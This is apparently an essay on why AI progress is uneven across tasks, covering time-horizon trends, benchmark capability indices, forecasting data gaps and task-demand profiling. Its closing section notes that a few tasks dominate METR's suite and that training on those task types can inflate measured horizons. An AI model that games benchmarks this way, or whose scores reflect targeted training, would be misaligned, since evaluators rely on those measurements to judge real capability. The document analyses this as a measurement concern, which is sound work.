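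Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on such tasks would be years to decades, while the 90% horizon would be more like hours or days. By the summer, according to *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, AI systems had rewritten Bun, a large software tool, in another programming language in a week and had replicated whole programs that took years to create. These cases fit the forecast, but they are successes that people chose to report, so they don't give a success rate.

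Software is also harder to check automatically than it looks. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass a well-known benchmark's automatic tests. The AI systems could not revise their work after criticism, as a human developer would, so METR does not present this as a fundamental limit.

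Eli Lifland, a co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, used a similar point to argue that coding may not stay far ahead of other work. Steve Newman quotes his reasoning in the post *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* (2025). A coding task of a few hours may be much easier to train on than less checkable work of the same length. But a coding project that takes months has many intermediate steps whose quality is hard to judge, and its goals are often vague. Developers would then face the same problem in coding as in other work, and AI that had learned to handle it in coding should also handle it elsewhere.

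Greenblatt's results suggest that Lifland was right about some long projects and wrong about others. AI can create its own intermediate checks and keep working for months on a program that is specified exactly, but its design judgment often holds it back when the goals are vague. Progress therefore seems to be fast on some kinds of software work and slow on others, and a forecast for "coding" as a whole combines them.

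Another reply is that a task can look impossible to check because AI is still bad at it. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested whether 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, could reproduce a 2018 AI safety experiment in which two programs argue over which digit a picture shows. Each model had three attempts, and the experimenter counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when judged as simply right or wrong, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. In 2023, the attempts were so poor that an automatic check would have found almost no difference between them.

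This example covers one task, and the 14 requirements could be written down because a correct answer already existed. Nobody has such a list for a good business strategy. But the example shows why "we can't imagine how to score this" is a poor reason to expect AI never to improve at something.

### Original ideas

Some tasks are easy to check but need an idea that small improvements won't lead to. Greenblatt's examples are programs that run on many machines at once and software built around new algorithms. When he asked AI to improve an AI research result that people had already optimised well, it made progress that would take a strong professional between a few days and a little over a week. It spent most of its time on minor adjustments and was bad at choosing which ideas to pursue.

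He thinks that AI's judgment in such matters is improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. One explanation he offers is that judgment comes mostly from pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, which he guesses is progressing two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If so, AI is improving more slowly at work that depends on original ideas than it is overall.

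A reader's comment on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests that which tasks lag depends on whether people could split the work up. The test is how large T must be for a company to finish the project with an unlimited supply of workers who each leave after T hours. To copy an existing program, each worker can pick a failing test, fix it and hand over, so a few days may be enough even if one person would need years. Measured this way, AI's horizon on Greenblatt's projects might also be only a few days. Greenblatt broadly agreed, but pointed out that AI could then have a large effect at quite short horizons, because it can supply so much labour. On the commenter's view, a task that one person has to keep in mind as a whole for a year would lag even if the result were easy to check.

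The best evidence that AI can have original ideas comes from mathematics. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten AI results in mathematics and computer science, in subfields that usually take years to master, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* reports a judgment that Anthropic's model Fable, which found a counterexample that summer, was "highly unlikely" to have done so by brute force. Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* describes a more sceptical view, that AI excels at combining insights from existing literature but is still worse than people at making truly novel leaps.

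Even if the sceptics are right that AI only combined known insights, people solve many problems that way, and specialists had failed to solve these. But bad ideas do little harm in mathematics, because a system can try a thousand approaches and keep the one that leads to a valid proof. A pharmaceutical company that needs years to test each idea has to choose well at the start, and the mathematical results provide little evidence about whether AI could do that.

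### Learning inside organisations and on the job

Narayanan's claim that AI must often learn inside real organisations rests partly on the harm errors can do. In his Asterisk debate with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he points out that AI tools for writing research reports became useful before AI shopping agents did. A reader can ignore a bad paragraph, but a wrong purchase costs money. A company will not let a system learn by making thousands of mistakes with its customers.

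Cotra replies that practice on other tasks could greatly reduce the experience a system needs to learn a job. She imagines that ten million rounds of video games might cut the real examples needed to train an AI lawyer from ten million to ten thousand. She also thinks AI may be unreliable because it lacks one or two abilities, such as noticing its own mistakes. A system that gained them could become reliable at many jobs without practising each one.

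Cotra and Narayanan agreed that it would count against Narayanan's view if developers could train a real-world skill almost entirely in the lab, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. In answer to a question from Cotra, Narayanan said he would also change his assessment significantly if, in 2025 or 2026, there were a general personal assistant that could send emails and book flights and that he would want to use.

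Such products now exist. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (Fortune, December 2026) describes OpenAI's Dots, launched in September, which can browse the web, send email and make purchases through a user's accounts. Whether they meet Cotra's test depends on how reliable they are, which a launch doesn't show. If OpenAI made them reliable by learning from customers' use, that would support Narayanan's account of how AI learns, but not his expectation that it would take long.

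Patel argues that AI models, unlike people, don't keep improving after they start a job. He had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast and rated the models five out of ten at tasks such as tidying transcripts and picking clips. A new human editor might also start at that level but would improve over six months. A model picks up some of his preferences during a session but loses them when the session ends. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. He thought that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of office jobs would disappear.

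Greenblatt replied in the comments below the essay that he thought people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do much the same. AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each experience, but he regarded both as differences of degree that were shrinking. He also thought something else was holding AI back on most tasks. In software, AI could not yet match what a person did in three hours, which is too short for learning on the job to explain the difference.

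In the fire analogy, Greenblatt's view is that the lagging tasks are like wet ground, which slows a fire, while Patel thinks they are closer to a firebreak, which can stop one. Patel still expects AI to get past this barrier, and gives a 50% chance that by 2032 it will learn any office job as easily as a person does. One *AI 2027* co-author replied that he would give the same odds by the end of 2028, because AI would by then be speeding up AI research. He also described a crude first version of this kind of learning, in which developers retrain a model every week, and later every day, on data that include its recent work.

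Those dates are still ahead, but one forecast in the essay can soon be checked. The Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken had told Patel that by the end of 2026 an AI would be able to do someone's taxes, including searching their email, requesting missing invoices and submitting the form. Patel gave even odds that an AI could do this for a small business by 2028. Dots and similar assistants can already take several of these steps, but the forecast was about doing the whole job reliably.

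### Does ability still spread?

All of these causes matter less if transfer is common, meaning that training on some tasks also improves performance on others. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), by the AI researcher Daniel Paleka, argues that transfer is less common than it used to be. Developers once trained a separate system for each task. Between about 2019 and 2023 they trained models on broad internet text, and the models improved at almost everything, including things nobody had aimed for. Since then, gains have again come from targeted training with carefully chosen data and practice environments. Paleka expects reinforcement learning to generalise somewhat further at some point, but he doubts the broad gains of 2019 to 2023 will return, because the remaining skills are more specialised and less related to one another.

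He also thinks developers care most about automating AI research and will leave most other work until later. Progress at teaching or writing fiction would then look slow for some years and speed up abruptly when developers turned to it. If he is right, AI lags at some tasks only because developers haven't worked on them yet, like ground that hasn't burned because nobody has lit it. We could then infer little about future progress at those tasks from the current rate.

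Narayanan asked what would make AI's abilities more even, since models trained on questions with clear answers seemed to be making them more uneven. Cotra thinks the unevenness may disappear all at once, because the large companies are aiming for a general system and put only as much effort into products as they need to.

Toner thinks the unevenness could last, even if AI eventually surpasses people at most or all tasks. Many people expect it to end when companies can hire an AI as they would a remote worker, or when AI can do the research needed to fix its own weaknesses, but she thinks several of its causes lie in the work itself. For example, a colleague of hers manages research funds at Georgetown University, which involves dealing with awkward websites and sometimes outdated guidance, and knowing whom to call for an exception. Little of this fits into a prompt, and a system built to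 handle it at Georgetown might be of little use elsewhere. Another cause is that some AI systems have to work against opponents. An army's AI, unlike a scientist's assistant, has an enemy trying to make it fail.

Greater general ability would help with some of this. A system with access to years of Georgetown emails could probably work out whom to call. Progress against an enemy is harder to predict because the enemy's AI improves too.

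### Mathematics far ahead of office work

Jacob Hilton, who works on mathematical approaches to AI safety, has made the most specific forecast of lasting unevenness. He wrote *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* after AI reached gold-medal standard at the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. He saw a serious possibility that AI would be vastly better than people at mathematics within four to eight years. It might then remain worse than people at most office jobs for several years, he thought. By "vastly better" he meant that AI could settle within a couple of hours any problem whose proof a mathematician might have found in ten years. He set aside the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, as well as any catastrophe or agreed slowdown.

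Hilton notes that researchers needed relatively little effort to build superhuman AI wherever computers could score attempts automatically, as in board games and video games. To reach that level in mathematics, developers would need a large supply of new problems of graded difficulty and a reliable way to translate ordinary mathematics into a form that a computer can check. He thought both were achievable. Office work requires slow and expensive feedback from the real world. Companies will pay for that feedback once it is worthwhile, but he thought building the means to collect it could plausibly take two to five years or more. He expected skill in mathematics to be only of limited help with other work, since advanced mathematics depends on specialist intuitions that don't transfer well to other fields even in people.

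One reader objected that AI might instead learn to check ordinary written proofs, and that this skill could carry over to software and other work that is fairly easy to check. Hilton agreed that such software would stay close to mathematics, but said that most tasks in the economy are harder to check. The same reader thought that leaving out the effect of AI on AI research "might be doing a lot of the work". This omission is probably the forecast's weakest point, because AI that is superhuman at everything checkable would speed up at least some AI research.

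AI has progressed faster in mathematics than cautious observers expected. Willison (2025) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who wrote in July 2025 that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. AI contributed to a proof in November 2026. In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, told Understanding AI that AI would "very shortly" become robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians do (*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). Hilton wrote about a year after making his own forecast that he had, if anything, underestimated the pace.

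Litt had also listed what he saw as the obstacles to AI doing important mathematics, including long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data, and said they also kept AI from doing many jobs. AI has now overcome them well enough to do important mathematics, so they may be less of a barrier elsewhere than they seemed. Or they may have been manageable only in mathematics because the work is easy to check, as Hilton's argument implies. His claim about office jobs is still open, and rapid progress in mathematics is consistent with either a short or a long lag.

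### A checklist for three tasks

Forecasters can turn the proposed causes of lag into questions they can answer before any AI attempts a task. The answers below are rough judgments for three kinds of work.

| Question | Proving a given theorem | Running a sales negotiation | Choosing a research direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there plenty of examples to learn from? | Yes, and AI can generate more | Some, but companies keep most of them private | Few, since papers rarely describe the directions people rejected |
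| Can developers score an attempt cheaply? | Yes, with a proof checker | Partly: the price is clear at once, the customer's loyalty much later | No, the value may take years to appear |
| Can the AI find and fix its mistakes as it works? | Yes | Hardly, because it cannot take back an offer | Partly, with small trial experiments |
| Can it succeed without an original idea? | Sometimes | Usually | Rarely |
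| Can it practise without costly errors? | Yes | Only with simulated customers | Only on small projects |
| Can it manage without knowledge gained on the job? | Mostly | No | Partly |

Proving a theorem has only one of the features that might make a task lag, the need for original ideas. Even so, trying ideas that fail takes few resources in this case. Deciding which theorem is worth proving is more like choosing a research direction. A reader of Hilton's forecast remarked that some mathematicians think their field is held back more by a lack of new ideas about what to prove than by the difficulty of proving things.

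Sales negotiation involves some skills that AI should learn quickly and others that may take much longer. Toner describes Project Vend, in which Anthropic let Claude run a small shop for its staff. When someone offered $100 for drinks that cost $15, Claude said it would consider the offer, and it sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost. Developers can score mistakes like these within seconds, so they should be among the first to disappear. Toner expects AI to take much longer to learn how to build trust with a supplier over the years, or manage a video call full of people who want different things. Simulated customers would give AI plenty of practice, but someone would have to show that skill with them carries over to real ones. Narayanan said in his debate with Cotra that truly convincing simulations would be evidence against his speed limit.

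Choosing a research direction looks like the slowest skill to improve. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had expressed strong confidence. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher and 50% for guessing. Most models scored close to chance, including some of the best at carrying out long tasks. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points because there were so few pairs. The scores measure agreement with experts, because nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded. According to a comment in the discussion of *TASTE*, models would probably already be much stronger in general if training on one hard-to-check benchmark carried over very well to other work.

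On this task the checklist conflicts with Erdil's evolutionary argument that research will be among the first work AI automates, because the skill is recent and people differ so much in it. The two are compatible if AI can soon carry out projects and find proofs while people go on choosing the questions for longer. That period may not last, since Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, and Fable 5 already scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions.

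## Statistical evidence: do scores on different benchmarks rise together?

The checklist relies on judgment, but forecasters can look at scores for tasks that people have measured. If systems that are better at mathematics are usually also better at programming, science questions and interpreting images, that is some reason to expect them to be better at unmeasured tasks too.

Scores are hard to compare because few systems have scores on the same benchmarks. Evaluators drop benchmarks once they saturate, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no informative benchmark in common. A capability index handles this by estimating one number for each system from whatever scores it has.

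### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted a method that psychologists use for exams and intelligence tests. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's steepness, and σ is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1. A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The steepness is high if the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then lets a system answer many more of them.

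Suppose two systems score 88% and 27% on a benchmark with α = 1. The logistic curve reaches 88% at about x = 2 and 27% at about x = −1, so the systems are 3 units apart. On a benchmark with α = 4, the same scores would put them only 0.75 units apart.

If we add a second benchmark with α = 1 and a difficulty 3 units higher, the better system scores 27% on it and the weaker one about 2%. A new system that scores 88% on this harder benchmark is 3 units above the better system and 6 above the weaker one. The new system would score over 99% on the easier benchmark, so neither benchmark alone could measure the full 6-unit gap well.

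Nobody knows these values beforehand, so Ho and colleagues had a computer adjust all the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses together until the predicted scores came as close as possible to the real ones. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and left out models with three scores or fewer. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so they set both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On this scale the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

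Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

### The trend and its extrapolation

Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models had grown by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The growth was close to a straight line, although the formula contains no dates. Extending the line gave a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028, or about three more increases of 0.55 units.

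They call this a naive forecast because it leaves out what drives the trend. Slower growth in computing power could reduce the rate, and AI that helps with AI research could raise it. When they repeated the exercise with only the data available in September 2024, the forecast was slightly too low for the following year, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

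Converting the 2028 forecast to Epoch's scale allows an early check. One of the paper's units is worth about 24 points, judging by the two models that set the newer scale, so the forecast is about 167 points for November 2026 and about 192 for October 2028. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), about half a year ahead of the forecast.

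It is also close to the top of the range Epoch predicted from more recent data. Using scores available on 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best models had gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, up from 6 points a year before then. Extending the newer trend gave a predicted score of 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. But some of the difference may come from a change in method, because Epoch switched to a Bayesian model on 4 November. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) introduced that model to give better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

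### The shared factor

A formula that gives each model a single number predicts benchmark scores fairly well. On average, it explains 81% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% for those with more than 25. Systems that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on the others, so statisticians would say that the scores have a shared factor, as scores on human intelligence tests do.

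The exceptions follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a software benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted, and Gemini models better, on a benchmark that includes images. In a separate analysis of nearly the same data, Greg Burnham found a second factor, which he named "Claudiness", that combines strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.

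A similar split has appeared in newer models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Fable 5.1 led on software benchmarks, 167 to 164, while Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics. Epoch puts every subject on the same scale as the overall index, so a 170 in mathematics means that Astra does as well there as a typical model with an overall score of 170. The subject scores can therefore be used to compare models, but not to determine whether Astra, or AI in general, is better at mathematics than at software in absolute terms.

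The shared factor is weaker evidence of transfer than the comparison with human intelligence suggests. Psychologists can compare people of the same age, but the 179 models came out over several years, during which developers used more computing power, collected more data and worked on many skills at once. Even if training on mathematics did nothing for programming, newer models would be better at both. Better evidence would come from comparing models released at about the same time, or from experiments that add one kind of training and measure its effect on other tasks.

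A shared factor also doesn't mean AI improves equally fast on all tasks. If capability grows by 0.55 units a year, the x in σ(x) grows by 0.55 × α a year, so a system moves along the curve four times as fast on a benchmark with α = 4 as on one with α = 1. The table shows three imaginary benchmarks that all fit the formula perfectly.

| Benchmark | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
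|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading: α = 4, difficulty equal to today's capability | 50% | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Gap in level: α = 4, difficulty 1.1 units higher | 1% | 10% | 50% | 99% |
| Gap in rate: α = 1, difficulty equal to today's capability | 50% | 63% | 75% | 90% |

On the benchmark with a gap in level, AI always reaches a given score two years later than on the leading benchmark. On the benchmark with a gap in rate, it takes four years to make the progress it makes in one year on the leading benchmark. A forecaster who knew only that one factor explained all the scores could not tell which row a new kind of task belonged to.

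The steepness estimates do not settle this either. A benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard questions has a low α however fast AI is improving at that kind of work. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the data contain little information about either steepness or difficulty. Ho and colleagues think this probably led them to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

For a task with no scores at all, such as negotiating a merger, the index provides no estimate of either. Its benchmarks are probably skewed towards mathematics and reasoning, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, so the shared factor may partly reflect ability on tasks with clear answers. A high score does not guarantee good work elsewhere. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of the index's top two models met Epoch's standard for its own employees.

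### Whether every point is worth the same

Epoch AI says that, in theory, a 10-point gain on the index should be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. This matters for any claim that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down. But the size of a point comes from the logistic curve, which researchers chose because it is simple and conventional. Other S-shaped curves would space the scores differently.

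Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 50%, 88% and 99% on the same benchmark. The table shows how far apart they are on three curves, each with its own unit. The complementary log-log curve is S-shaped like the others, but flattens out more abruptly at the top than at the bottom.

| Curve | From 50% to 88% | From 88% to 99% | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.99 | 2.60 | Speeding up |
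| Normal | 1.17 | 1.15 | Steady |
| Complementary log-log | 1.12 | 0.78 | Slowing down |

Perfect scores cause a related problem. No finite capability produces a score of exactly 100% on the logistic curve, so a statistician may have to replace 100% with a slightly lower score. If α = 1, using 99% puts the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and using 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the new version of the ECI.

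With many overlapping benchmarks, the choice of curve probably makes little difference to the broad trend. If we ignore the distances between models and rank them from worst to best, the ranks have a correlation of about 0.97 with the index. This doesn't show that the distances are right, because ranks are a poor measure of the speed of progress. They depend on how many models developers release, so ten tiny upgrades raise the top rank more than one big improvement does.

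A more serious problem is that people design benchmarks around current models. The formula allows benchmarks to differ in difficulty and steepness, but assumes the curve otherwise has the same shape for all of them. Without this assumption, no one could tell from the scores whether progress had sped up or the tests had changed. If new benchmarks measure finer differences between models, for example, slow progress can look fast.

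Something like this may have happened in 2024. Developers introduced reasoning models while benchmark builders were adding many tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the tasks those models do best. Benchmarks released since then are on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. The apparent doubling in the speed of progress may therefore partly reflect a change in what the index measures.

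In its April 2026 report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI looked for the same change in other measures. It found a speed-up in METR's time horizon and in a set of mathematics benchmarks, but not in WeirdML, a single benchmark of machine-learning problems. The agreement between most of the measures is some evidence that the speed-up was real, but not fully independent evidence, because the time horizon and the mathematics set also rely on newer reasoning tasks at the difficult end. Epoch adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. If so, a gap between their rate of progress and that of the measured tasks may have opened or widened in 2024.

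The date of the change is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated that growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024, several months before the first reasoning model. But their method also detected a speed-up 38% of the time in artificial data that had none, so they recommend using it only to prompt further investigation.

Researchers could make the unit more meaningful by building a set of benchmarks with equal steepness. A gain of one unit would then multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every question. But the unit would still measure only success at answering questions. If one person gets six out of ten on a maths test and another gets four, few people would conclude the first is 50% better at mathematics.

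These objections barely weaken the claim that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4, but they are much more serious for a forecast that depends on the shape of the curve, or for a comparison of how fast AI is improving at two kinds of work. Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by predicting something concrete, such as the share of a company's invoices that AI will process without a mistake.

### Gaps in the forecasting record

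An index can combine scores from many sources, but other forecasts need several measurements of the same systems, and these are often missing. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones. Costa concluded that the public data could not support such a forecast without strong assumptions, so he published an audit of the data instead.

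The audit covers 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Of these, 43 have an estimate of the computing power used in training and 26 have a time horizon from METR, but only 7 have both. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems lack a computing power estimate because their developers have not published enough information, and METR has not measured any of the 35 systems whose weights anyone can download. A forecaster who wants to predict horizons from computing power therefore has only seven data points, which are not representative of the 62 systems.

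Costa also studied the effect of replacing a test with a new version, using seven systems that had horizons from both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of METR's measurements. A doubling on the old version corresponded to growth by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. Switching versions would therefore shorten a seven-month doubling time to just under six months without any change in AI. With so few systems, the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice as large.

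His other example supports the objection about scales. Six systems had scores on both MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On a logistic scale, gains on the new test were about the same size as gains on the old one. They were 1.3 times as large in raw percentages and about twice as large on a logarithmic scale. The scores were the same, so the apparent relation between the tests depended on the scale Costa used. Evaluators would need to run between 23 and 31 systems on both versions of a test to detect a 10% distortion reliably.

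METR also produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73%. The figure of 52 matches two horizons, at 50% and 80% reliability, for each of the 26 systems METR measured. These results share tasks and methods, so an error in a shared task or method could affect all of them.

Costa chose systems that suited his planned forecast and does not present them as a complete list. A sample built around another question would probably depend less on METR. Ho and colleagues, for example, used 38 benchmarks and did not need to know how much computing power went into any model. But the audit is a good reason to distrust narrow error margins around a forecast date, since they usually leave out measurement uncertainty.

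### From benchmark scores to general ability

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse see a serious chance of AI far smarter than people within a decade. As evidence of rapid progress, they cite AI overtaking doctoral-level experts on GPQA, along with results on tests of software engineering and machine-learning research.

These results support a claim about research in general only if the tests predict performance outside the tests. Psychologists have studied this question at length for intelligence tests, but there is much less such work on AI benchmarks. Models may also have seen the questions, or very similar ones, during training. In early 2025, models seemed to generalise poorly to a set of new mathematics problems, on which the best model scored 25% and all the others less than 5%. That example was soon out of date, since AI reached gold-medal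 standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad the same summer. The lack of evidence about what the tests predict is a better objection, because higher scores on the same tests can't resolve it.

One of the paper's two authors has since agreed that good benchmark results do not necessarily carry over to real work. As another argument for breadth, the author said that if someone had written a long, varied list of mental skills before knowing what language models were good at, the best models would now do well on the large majority of them. The author also gave reasons why this breadth might have little effect on research. If AI made a fifth of a researcher's work a thousand times faster and did nothing for the rest, the researcher would get at most 25% more done. The author added that AI lacked some skills, such as carrying out long projects reliably, and that much of what experts know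 is not written down.

Choosing the skills before looking at the results avoids selecting whatever AI happens to do well. But the author was describing an expectation and had not run such a test.

### Predicting success on new tasks

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which Nature published in April 2026, describes ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method for predicting whether an AI system will succeed at a task it has never attempted. ADeLe rates each question by what someone would need to answer it, whereas a capability index estimates a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores on it.

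The ratings cover 18 dimensions of thought and knowledge, including attention, reasoning and how unusual the task is. A written guide describes the levels of each dimension, from 0 for questions that require almost nothing of that kind to 5+ for questions that require more than the guide's highest level. For example, a question about the boiling point of water might get a 1 for knowledge and a 0 for reasoning, while a difficult proof might get a 5 for reasoning. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the first version covers 16,108 text questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, for a total of 289,944 ratings.

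After a model has answered enough of these questions, researchers can draw up an ability profile showing how much of each demand it can handle before it starts to fail. They can then compare the profile with the demands of a new task. The ratings depend on a question's content, so they stay the same when better models arrive. This avoids part of the problem with benchmarks designed around current models, although people still choose which questions to include.

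According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), the researchers' ratings showed that many benchmarks test abilities other than the ones they are supposed to test. The profiles also help explain why some studies find that AI can reason and others find that it can't: their tests demand very different levels of reasoning.

The researchers trained a separate program, called an assessor, to estimate from a question's ratings whether a given model would answer it correctly. They report high predictive power both on new questions from familiar tasks and on tasks and whole benchmarks that the assessor had not seen in training. The predictions about unseen benchmarks are more relevant here because they require the assessor to extrapolate from some tasks to others.

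Accuracy alone can make such predictions look better than they are. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, someone who always predicts success will be right 90% of the time. A useful assessor has to identify the other 10%, and its probabilities have to match how often the model succeeds.

Even the unseen benchmarks consisted of text questions that researchers could score. In the fire analogy, the assessor can predict how well one patch of dry grass will burn from how well others did. It could also make predictions about damp ground, because rating a task's demands does not require an answer key. A forecaster could rate the job of calming an angry supplier on all 18 dimensions and get an estimate of a model's chance of success, but someone would still have to judge real attempts to find out whether the estimate was accurate.

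The estimate could also be wrong if the task needs something outside the 18 dimensions. For example, if success depends on what a worker has learned over six months with a particular supplier, a rating based on a written description of the task may miss it. An ability profile also describes a model on only one date. To find which abilities improve more slowly, researchers would have to profile successive models. Because the demand levels stay fixed, this comparison would be less affected by changes in the tests than an index is.

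To cover more of human thought, Burnell and colleagues propose testing AI systems on a range of tasks for each of the ten faculties in their taxonomy. The tasks would vary in format and difficulty, developers would not have seen them, and an independent party would check them. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. Each system's profile would then show the percentage of those people it outperforms in each faculty.

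A result such as "better than 70% of adults at social cognition" would be easier to interpret than an index score of 174 and would not depend on which other models evaluators had tested. But it would stop being informative once AI outperformed nearly everyone, and equal steps in percentage would still not be equal steps in ability. Burnell and colleagues also say that developers should test AI on the work they want it to do, whatever its profile. So far they have published profiles only of hypothetical systems, and many of the benchmarks they would need do not exist yet.

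## Timed tasks: how far the time-horizon trend holds outside software

A time horizon is easier to interpret than a score on a capability index because it is measured in hours of a skilled person's work. In principle, researchers can put any task on this scale by timing people who do it. In practice, they have mostly timed software work, so a forecaster who applies the trend to other work is again extrapolating from some tasks to all of them.

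### How METR measures a horizon

The method comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), whose study for METR, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks in three sets:

- 66 single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names
- 97 software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, such as fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes)
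- 7 machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each

A computer scores every attempt. The human times come from professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts, and only about half of their attempts at the two longer sets of tasks succeeded. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. The researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks that had no human attempts.

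Kwa and colleagues then ran each AI system about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the system's 50% horizon, β is the steepness of the curve, and σ is the same logistic curve as in the capability index. With natural logarithms and β = 1, a system with a one-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon is in units of time because a task's difficulty is based on how long it takes humans, whereas the index bases a benchmark's difficulty on AI scores.

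The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). At 80% success the horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. Requiring more reliability therefore delays a given horizon by a fixed period. A fivefold gap is 2.3 doublings, or about 16 months.

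### A firm slope and uncertain levels

Tasks of the same length differ widely in how hard they are for AI. If a suite contains easy ones, every system's horizon will be too long by a similar factor, so the doubling time will barely change. This is why Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in the horizon of any one model.

Time-horizon estimates for single models have wide margins of error. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That same month, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the intervals, but models soon outgrew the new tasks as well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude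 Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

A March note by METR (2026) identifies the choice of tasks as the most important source of this uncertainty, ahead of the choice of statistical method. About 230 tasks covered lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so a few of them could determine a result. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the older suite fell in the range of a few hours that mattered for the best models of the time, and that most of those were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning engineering. OpenAI had said publicly that it was training its programming models for both. One or two extra successes would have lengthened the horizon noticeably, but would have been weak evidence of progress on tasks that OpenAI was not training for.

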